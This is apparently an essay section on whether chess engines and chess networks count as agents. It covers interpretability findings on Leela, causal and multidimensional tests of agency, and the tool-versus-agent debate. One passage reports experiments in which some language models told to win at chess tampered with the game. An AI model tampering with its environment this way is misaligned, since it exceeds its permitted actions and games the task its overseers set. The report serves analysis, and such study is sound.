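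Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found some signs that the network compares lines of play. In 609 puzzles with two promising lines, the network often switched to one line when he disrupted the squares that mattered for the other. He also found traces of moves up to seven plies ahead, though the seventh seemed close to the limit. The effects varied greatly with the type of position and were sometimes weak, so the network does not seem to use one method for all positions.

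### When the network finds the answer and plays something else

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied the same network and found that looking ahead does not always decide its move. They converted each layer's output into a choice of move, as if the network had stopped there. In many puzzles, an intermediate layer gave the right move, but later layers replaced it with a worse one.

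They called these "forgotten puzzles" and collected 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. The look-ahead seemed to work normally in the forgotten puzzles. Most of the right moves were part of a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Nearly half of the puzzles ended in checkmate.

The later layers generally favoured safer moves. When the researchers adjusted the network's internal numbers to counteract this, it found the right move in 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. Leela's network also outputs an estimate of the result. In 97% of the puzzles, this estimate was higher for the position after the right move than for the one after the move the network chose.

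These results make it harder to settle the question of agency by finding a plan inside the machine, because a plan that doesn't affect the move can't make the move an action. But a player who sees a winning sacrifice and loses her nerve is still an agent, so an occasional failure like this shouldn't count against the network either. A harder problem is that the network's estimate of the result and its choice of move imply different answers about which move it believed was better. In the complete engine, the search uses both outputs and can override the policy.

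*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines BT4, a newer and stronger Leela network that, without search, won all five of its games against a human player rated above 2100. Other networks handle positions where search is unreliable. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), the Leela team gives the example of a fortress, a position in which the weaker side can hold out indefinitely. Their network found the only move that draws and correctly evaluated the position as a draw.

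### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. Applying this test doesn't require finding a plan. A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly stops the water as well as a valve does, but it would not have been a different size if the pipe had been wider. Kenton and colleagues think their test improves on the approach of Orseau and colleagues, which is based only on what a system actually does and so might mistake the rock for an agent.

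Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but there is ice on the floor, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability p and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q and on the left otherwise. If the mouse tries to go right, it finds the cheese with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

With p = 0.75 and q = 0.9, the probability is 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70, so the mouse should go right. If someone changes q to 0.1, the probability falls to 0.30, and the mouse should go left. A mouse that learns about the change and switches sides passes the test. A clockwork mouse that always turns right fails, even though it behaved exactly like the real one before the cheese moved.

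A change to the rules of chess can serve the same purpose. Suppose that a capturing piece now leaves the board along with the piece it captures, and that kings can't capture. White's queen can take an undefended rook, or White can play a quiet move worth +0.3. The capture would win five points of material under the old rules, but under the new ones White also loses the queen, for a net loss of four points.

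| System | White's move after the rule change | Passes the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that has been given the new rule | Quiet move | Yes |
| Frozen policy network without search | Queen takes rook | No |
| Network together with its training process | Queen takes rook at first, the quiet move later | Yes |

Given only the new rule, the search engine works out the position after the capture, finds White four points worse off, and chooses the quiet move. A frozen policy network receives the same position as before, so it returns the same move, however many queens it loses. More varied training positions wouldn't help by themselves. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes a network trained to return a move for any arrangement of pieces, but it learned from Stockfish 17's output under the ordinary rules, so it would presumably take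 the rook as well.

If the network starts playing against itself under the new rule, it will lose games by giving up its queen, and training will gradually make such captures less likely. But the training process is responding to the rule, while the network at any given moment is a fixed function from positions to moves. Kenton and colleagues draw the same conclusion about reinforcement learning in general, that the training process is an agent but the finished policy usually isn't. Similarly, they count a thermostat as an agent only if one includes the process that created it. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat carries on as before, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known.

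A frozen network can plan, at least in a limited way, and still fail the causal test. Leela's look-ahead depends partly on attention heads that follow the ordinary moves of the knight, bishop and rook, and in a frozen network those heads can't adapt to the new capture rule. The complete Leela engine would probably do better with the same frozen network. If a programmer added the new rule to its search, the search would reach positions in which White had no queen, and the network would presumably give those a low value. The network would still misjudge many other positions, because it would overestimate the danger of threats to capture.

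### What counts as a change

One objection is that the search engine passes too easily. A programmer had to edit its code, so perhaps she replaced the engine with a different one instead of changing its world. If only the program that referees the game had the new rule, the engine would keep giving up its queen, whereas a person would stop after doing so once or twice. Kenton and colleagues require that the system can find out about the change, as the mouse can through repeated trials. An engine that read the rules from a file before each game would meet that requirement more convincingly, since the same program would play both versions of chess.

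The frozen network's failure is also open to dispute. When Jenner and colleagues removed a piece so that a winning sacrifice no longer worked, the network changed its evaluation of the sacrifice, so it responded to a change in the move's effect. This response doesn't count in the causal test because the network observes the position, while the test concerns the rules that connect moves with their results.

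But a designer can make a rule part of the network's input. Suppose she adds one input that indicates whether capturing pieces leave the board, trains the network on both kinds of chess, and then freezes it. The network could now take the rook when the input is off and leave it alone when the input is on. Freezing a network therefore doesn't prevent it from adapting to this rule, although it would still fail if she invented another.

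*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) makes a related objection to the test. It compares two descriptions of essentially the same causal system, one with separate variables for the rules that govern the other variables and one without. The test finds an agent only in the first description. Kenton and colleagues themselves accept that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the modeller includes. So the test gives a clear answer only after someone has decided which changes matter.

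Treating the training process as the agent raises a further difficulty. A thermostat together with its designers passes the test, but mainly because the designers are people, and the same is true of Stockfish and its developers. Self-play training is a better candidate for an agent in its own right, because it can detect that captures have become dangerous even if nobody running it has realised this. Even then, the file on a player's phone would be something an agent had produced, like a letter, and not the agent itself.

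Butlin disagrees. He thinks a network that learned from the results of its own moves remains an agent after training stops. But the network in the look-ahead experiments may not qualify even on his view. Jenner and colleagues mention that it was trained by supervised learning on the searches of an earlier Leela network, and Butlin denies that a system trained to imitate a reinforcement learner is an agent. The best evidence of planning inside a chess network therefore comes from one that probably meets neither Butlin's criterion for agency nor the causal one.

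### Pieces that move themselves

The number of agents the causal test finds can also depend on how detailed the diagram is. Kenton and colleagues discuss a learning program with two parts, a critic that predicts the reward for each action and an actor that chooses actions using those predictions. The test finds two agents in a detailed diagram, because each part adapts to meet its own target, but only one in a simpler diagram that leaves out the critic.

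*Chess as a Model of Collective Intelligence* (Kofman, Campitelli and Levin, 2025) presents a chess program in which the possible agents are easier to picture. Each piece evaluates its own moves. It detects other pieces only within a limited distance, has no memory of earlier moves and can't plan ahead. It mainly tries to capture enemy pieces and avoid capture, and pieces can share the enemy king's location. On each turn, the piece with the strongest claim to move does so.

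The researchers first wrote the pieces' rules by hand. The pieces won about 20% of their games against a version of Stockfish that always played its third-best move. An evolutionary program then tried different settings for the rules, such as how much danger a piece should accept, and kept those that won more games. The best teams won 44% of their games against a somewhat stronger opponent. The researchers estimated the pieces' playing strength at up to 1050, about the level of a novice.

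Kofman and colleagues describe checkmate as the purpose of the whole team, and say this purpose emerged without being written into the pieces' rules. An observer could easily get this impression. The pawns advanced as if to become queens, although they had no information about promotion, and the other pieces came out early and attacked.

The endings make it less convincing. The pieces often surrounded the enemy king so that it had no legal move but wasn't in check, which is a draw by stalemate. Campitelli, a former chess coach, played against the program and compared it to a clever six-year-old who has just learned the rules. He thought it gave checkmate only by chance. Someone who assumed the program was aiming for checkmate would predict its moves fairly well in the middle of the game but badly at the end. So even Dennett's test, which ignores the mechanism, gives a reason to doubt that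 the team has this goal.

The pieces are not very independent either. They all follow the same rules, and a central procedure compares their claims and decides which one moves. They would also fail the causal test if a piece that made a capture were then removed from the board, because under the hand-written rules they would still capture whenever they could.

The evolutionary program would respond to that change, since teams that captured recklessly would win less often and their settings would die out. It had already changed what the pieces pursued. The researchers had given each piece a "hunger" that grew until the piece made a capture, and evolution reduced its influence almost to nothing, apparently because it didn't help the team win. If anything in the experiment was adapting in order to win at chess, it was the selection process, and the researchers had programmed it to count wins.

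## Agency by degrees, and the limits of a machine confined to the board

The tests described so far often give different results for the same program, as Butlin's test and Barandiaran and colleagues' test do for AlphaZero. Some researchers conclude that no single line separates agents from everything else. Some of them think whether a system is an agent depends on how someone describes it. Others think agency has several dimensions, and a system can score high on one and low on another.

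### What the observer records

*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) proposes three criteria for agency. A system is interactive if it responds to a stimulus by changing its state, autonomous if it can change its state without a stimulus, and adaptable if it can change the rules by which its state changes. None of these criteria requires beliefs, feelings or free will.

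They added that a system meets or fails the criteria only at a "level of abstraction", which is set by the features an observer chooses to record. Two people who record different features of the same machine can reach different verdicts without either being mistaken. AlphaZero came much later, but the criteria are easy to apply to it during training.

| What the observer records | Interactive? | Autonomous? | Adaptable? |
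|---|---|---|---|
| Moves in a single game | Yes | No | No |
| Moves and the running search | Yes | Yes | No |
| Moves and search over many training games | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| All of that, plus the code of the training procedure | Yes | Yes | No |

Someone who sees only the moves of one AlphaZero game sees a program that does nothing until its opponent has moved. If she can also watch the search, she sees the program's state change many times without new input. Over thousands of games, its replies to the same position change, so it looks adaptable. But a programmer who reads the training procedure finds one fixed rule for adjusting the network, which AlphaZero follows throughout training.

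It is odd that AlphaZero should stop being an agent when the observer learns more about it. The fixed rule need not be the only proper description of AlphaZero, just as an account of the brain's mechanism is not the only proper description of a person, but that doesn't settle which level of description to choose. A player who will face AlphaZero after another month of training needs to know that its play will change, while a developer looking for an error needs the fixed rule.

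The choice of level also can't settle who is responsible for a program. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), a reply to Floridi and Sanders, asks whether a program that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for it. The designer could escape responsibility far too easily if she only had to choose a level that left out her own work.

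Wissuchek and Zschech (2025), in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, point out that the three criteria leave out goals, and add goal-directed behaviour as a fourth. Without it, a program that played random legal moves would qualify as an agent if it ran by itself and kept changing how it picked them, even though it wasn't trying to do anything.

### Several scales instead of one line

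In *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2025), the philosopher Leonard Dung starts with goals and describes agency along five dimensions.

A system is minimally goal-directed if it passes something like Dennett's test by seeking out or maintaining certain states in many different situations. Dung says that a chess engine meets this standard and a pocket calculator does not. To be more goal-directed, a system must represent how good outcomes are separately from which actions lead to them, and combine the two to choose. An engine that searches does this with its evaluation function and the rules of chess. A network that has only learned which moves tend to work chooses in a way closer to what psychologists call habit.

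Autonomy is the ability to start acting without being prompted and, at higher levels, to rely on what one has learned. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without someone else stepping in. Planning includes looking far ahead, but Dung, following Butlin, also requires the system to have learned which steps are useful for later ones. Intentionality means acting for reasons in a demanding sense, which probably requires beliefs and the ability to reflect on one's reasons.

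To help regulators match oversight to the kind of system they face, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Their efficacy rating combines how much a system can change its environment with whether that environment is simulated, mediated (the system affects the outside world only through people) or physical.

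They rate one game-playing program, AlphaGo. It gets 3 for autonomy because it evaluates positions and picks moves without supervision, although people start the games and handle technical problems. It gets only 1 for efficacy, 2 for goal complexity and 1 for generality.

The rating for goal complexity is surprising, because they give ChatGPT-3.5 a 3. They say elsewhere that a goal is more complex when reaching it takes more steps and offers more choices at each one, and they list the vast number of possible moves among the hardest problems AlphaGo faced. By that measure, winning at go is far more complex than answering most questions. But on their scale, a system rates higher mainly for dividing a goal into parts and balancing them against each other, and AlphaGo has a single goal, to maximize its chance of winning.

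The next table rates four systems on both sets of scales. The language-model agent's ratings in the last four rows are those Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools. The other scores do not come from either work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and newer models would probably rate higher.

| Scale | Thermostat | Stockfish | AlphaZero | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
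| Goal-directedness (Dung) | Minimal | High | High | At least minimal |
| Autonomy (Dung) | Minimal | Little or none | Some | Some |
| Efficacy (Dung) | High, over one temperature | Low | Low | Depends on its tools |
| Planning (Dung) | None | None that it learned | Some | Some |
| Intentionality (Dung) | None | None | None | Disputed |
| Autonomy (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel) | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Efficacy (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
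| Goal complexity (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Generality (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel) | 1 | 1 | 1 or 2 | 3 |

AlphaZero's generality score depends on whether the name refers to a trained network or to the training method. Each network plays one game, which earns a 1, but the method also produced strong players of shogi and go, which would earn a 2. Otherwise Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales don't distinguish AlphaZero from Stockfish, because they don't measure where a program's judgement came from. Dung's scales do distinguish them, but Stockfish gets no credit for planning, although it can calculate a checkmate many moves away.

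The thermostat scores higher than Stockfish on both efficacy scales because it changes the temperature of a real room without anyone's help. It also switches the heating on without waiting for a command. Dung says that one system has more agency than another, without qualification, only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. By that rule, neither the thermostat nor Stockfish has more agency than the other. So we can't place all machines on one line from mere tools to full agents.

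A system can score high on agency and still be a tool. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give a Waymo self-driving car a 4 on three of their four scales, yet a passenger can use it to get to the station. Their scales measure how much a system can do without help, and a person may want to use a machine precisely because it needs little help.

Dung still thinks a system must be minimally goal-directed to be an agent at all, since the other four dimensions describe ways of pursuing goals. The chess engine meets this requirement, but the calculator doesn't. Someone who accepts his account should therefore say that an engine is an agent, and then explain how limited an agent it is.

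### A fixed minimum

Bent (2025) sets a higher minimum in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*. She argues that researchers use the word for so many things that they can no longer compare results, and that vague usage could lead to bad policy. She grades agents on five dimensions, but a system must first meet three conditions. It must be able to make meaningful and lasting changes to its environment. It must plan in several steps to pursue goals that adapt to circumstances rather than stay fixed. And it must keep an up-to-date representation of its environment from one interaction to the next.

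Bent doesn't discuss chess engines, but on a strict reading they fail the condition about goals, because nothing that happens on the board changes their goal of winning.

Her examples suggest a looser reading, though. She counts an ordinary robot vacuum cleaner as an agent, even though its only goal is cleaning, because it adapts its route and returns to its charger when the battery is low. An engine adapts at least as much, attacking when that works and playing for a draw when it can no longer win. By the same standard, its goal should be adaptive enough too.

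The condition about keeping track of the environment separates different kinds of engine. The searchless network that Ruoss and colleagues built keeps no record between moves, so it doesn't meet the condition. Stockfish normally keeps some of its earlier analysis in memory during a game, which may be enough to meet it. As for lasting changes, a move alters the rest of the game, and Bent allows digital and even abstract environments. But an engine that only displays a move changes nothing on the board until somebody plays it.

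Other definitions with a threshold give different answers. Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, quotes one from List and the philosopher Philip Pettit, in which an agent must have states that depict how things are, states that specify how things should be, and a capacity to intervene when the two don't match. Their standard example is a simple robot, and an engine that makes its own moves seems to qualify just as easily. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, sets five requirements, including weighing what matters in the current situation, and still counts a program that plays games against itself as an autonomous agent. He considers it autonomous because nobody has authorised it to act on their behalf, wherever its goals came from.

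A fixed minimum is useful to people who write benchmarks or laws, because they need to know which systems a rule covers. But whether chess engines meet Bent's threshold depends on how strictly one reads "adaptive", so the threshold doesn't settle whether they are agents.

### Nothing but the board

However strong a chess engine becomes, it can do little more than return a move and a score. Its search tree contains only chess positions, so it can't take into account that the opponent might get tired or that somebody might unplug the computer. Making the engine a thousand times faster would let it search deeper, but still only through chess positions.

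*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik, Markelius and colleagues, 2023) lists four characteristics that go with increasing agency: how far a system can reach a goal without being told how, how much it affects the world without a human in between, how much it acts as if it were built for a particular objective, and how far ahead it plans. A strong chess engine rates highly on all of these except direct effect on the world, which depends entirely on what people connect it to.

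An engine chooses only among effects on a position, though its moves also affect people. Deep Blue's random move may have kept Kasparov's team up at night, but the program could not have picked it for that effect, because nothing in it represented Kasparov. A human player who bangs her piece down to rattle her opponent, by contrast, is choosing among effects on a person.

The same limit makes it hard to apply Floridi and Sanders's idea of a moral agent without a mind. They call an agent morally good if all its actions respect some threshold, which they define in terms of the features the observer records. When those features are only squares and pieces, no threshold has any moral content, because even a bad move, such as giving away a queen, wrongs nobody.

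An engine's narrow world doesn't rule out agency. A bacterium's world is narrow too, yet Barandiaran and colleagues count bacteria as agents of a kind, as does Dung. But a narrow world does limit how much an agent's goals can matter to anyone else. An engine pursues checkmate without restraint, and this is harmless because the only means it can consider are chess moves.

Systems with a wider choice of means can pursue the same goal differently. In experiments that Palisade Research reported in 2025, some language models told to win at chess tampered with the game. Stockfish has no way to consider anything outside the game, so the tampering does not show that the language models had a stronger desire to win.

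### Machines that advise and machines that act

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that people worried about advanced AI had overlooked the difference between tools and agents. He made the argument in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, an essay about a research group that studied the dangers of such systems. He said both kinds of program first calculate which action would do best by some measure, given the available data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool shows the user the result, along with alternatives and their likely consequences, and lets the user decide. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could but doesn't drive the car.

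A chess engine in analysis mode is as clear an example of a tool as Google Maps. It lists its five best moves, with a score and a line of play for each, and does nothing more until the user gives it another command.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the group Karnofsky was criticising, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* the same year. He thought Google Maps was a misleading model because a route is simple, and the user can judge it by a few things she already cares about, such as travel time. A program advising on a hard real-world problem would have to search an enormous number of possible plans. Nobody could check the consequences of the plan it recommended, so the program would also need a good idea of which consequences people would want to hear about. If that idea was wrong, a user could follow the advice and cause harm the program hadn't mentioned, so leaving the last step to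 a human would provide little protection.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer and researcher, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that users who let a program act will tend to outcompete those who don't, because people who must approve every step are slow and expensive. He also thought programs get better even at giving advice when they can take actions of their own, such as choosing what to compute next or which data to learn from.

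Chess gives some support to all three views. Karnofsky was right that a system can plan without acting, since engines have given superhuman advice for years without making a move on anyone's behalf. Yudkowsky was right that giving good advice requires searching for plans. An engine runs the same search whether it is advising a grandmaster or playing, and the grandmaster often can't check the result. Branwen's claim about learning fits AlphaZero, which developed its judgement by playing before people could consult it.

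But chess lacks the feature that worried Yudkowsky most. The rules specify every effect of a move, and everyone agrees on what counts as a win. The grandmaster can follow advice she doesn't understand because the worst possible result is a lost game. So the safety of chess engines' advice is weak evidence that a machine's advice about medicine or economic policy would be safe.

Branwen's argument about incentives also applies less to chess than to trading or transport. A commuter wants to arrive and hardly cares who drives, but most chess players want to play the game themselves. They use the engine for advice, usually after the game, although they would win more games if they let it choose their moves.

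Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped develop modern neural networks, and his colleagues have revived the idea of a machine that doesn't act. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would form theories to explain what it observes and answer questions with a stated degree of uncertainty. Karnofsky's tool still looks for the action that does best by some measure, but Bengio and his colleagues want to remove the system's preferences among outcomes as well as limit what it can do.

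They use a chess program to explain what they would remove. The program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, and they call such a preference an arbitrary choice between a goal and its opposite. A sign change is enough to make a minimax engine play to lose, which shows how arbitrary the choice is. They also say that a language model trained only to match the distribution of human text has no goal in this sense, but that further training usually gives it one.

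The network that Ruoss and colleagues trained comes close to a chess version of their proposal. By itself it only estimates winning chances, and the surrounding program could as easily pick the move with the lowest estimate as the one with the highest. A system can therefore contain a great deal of knowledge about winning without preferring to win. But turning the estimator into a player takes only a small addition, which is a problem for anyone who hopes such systems will stay as they are. The estimates used to train the network also didn't come from a neutral source, because Stockfish produced them by searching for winning moves.

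Yudkowsky returned to chess programs in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Nate Soares. The two use them to explain what they mean by a machine wanting something. A chess program defends its queen and looks for ways to win whether or not it feels anything, which is close to Dennett's view. But their warning is about machines that would pursue goals in the world at large, and the comparison with chess supports only part of it. The comparison shows that skilled pursuit of a goal doesn't require feelings, but not which goals a more general machine would have, since somebody wrote down the chess program's goal.

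*Agency from a causal perspective* distinguishes such systems from the ones Karnofsky had in mind. GPS navigation is somewhat goal-directed but, like a chess engine, has no drive to preserve itself. A program can try to avoid being switched off only if it can represent being switched off.

### The same engine with a different last step

Suppose a correspondence player leaves Stockfish running for an hour on a difficult position, and it returns a knight move. In one case, the move appears on her screen and she decides whether to send it. In the other, a script sends it to the server while she is asleep. The program, position, search and move are the same in both cases.

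| Criterion | Adviser | Automatic player |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness and planning | Same | Same |
| Efficacy (Dung) | None | Low |
| Efficacy (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel) | 2 | 1 |
| Direct effect (Chan and colleagues) | Low | High |
| Lasting change (Bent) | No | Yes, if the game counts as an environment |

Dung says that a system lacks even minimal efficacy if it only presents information that a human then acts on. The automatic player controls a virtual board, so it has a little efficacy.

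Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale gives a strange result when applied literally. The adviser influences the world through a person, so its environment is mediated and it scores a 2. The script confines the engine to a game on a server, which seems to be a simulated environment, so it scores a 1. The scale would then rate the engine as less effective once the human is removed. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel can't have intended this, since they contrast an AI that recommends trades with a more consequential one that carries them out. They describe the scale as a rough guide, and the trading example works because a market is already part of the outside world.

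A human intermediary may also not always matter. In 1997 members of IBM's team sat opposite Kasparov and moved the pieces for Deep Blue, and nobody thought a robot arm would have made it a different kind of match. Dung accepts that a person who can communicate only with her eyes has less efficacy, though she may score highly on everything else. If she told an assistant which moves to make, she would still be the one playing. An engine is an adviser when somebody else judges its output before acting on it. If an operator merely carries out its moves, the engine is in the same position as an automatic player.

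The correspondence player can therefore turn her adviser into an automatic player without writing a script, just by no longer judging its moves. She may have good reason to, as in this invented example. Over 25 games of 40 moves each, the engine proposes 1,000 moves, 10 of them mistakes. She catches two of the mistakes and gains 0.3 points each time, for a total of 0.6. But she also overrules 2% of the 990 good moves, or about 20, and loses 0.1 points each time, for a total of about 2. Overall, she loses about 1.4 points by using her own judgement. If she cares only about her score, she should send whatever the engine returns, as Branwen would predict.

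The script makes a practical difference even if she would have approved every move. If she notices that she entered the position wrongly, or decides that she would rather offer a draw to a friend who is ill, she can act on it when the engine only advises, whereas the automatic player will already have moved. No amount of search would let the engine account for these things, so her veto has some value even when she can't improve on its chess.

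A script that sends the engine's moves to a server adds no goal to the engine and nothing to its search tree. The engine has no information about whether its move will go to a screen or a server, and it would return the same move in either case. If someone connected the output to a robot arm instead, the engine would gain physical power but still have no representation of a child's hand above the board, so the people who built the arm would have to take precautions.

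The script also doesn't let the engine decide whether to play. Ferreira thinks the central problem for more advanced agents is judging whether a situation calls for action or whether it would be better to wait, ask or do nothing. An automatic player moves whenever its turn comes. To have even a small part of that ability, it would have to choose which games to enter, or ask its owner whether she still wanted to win the current one.
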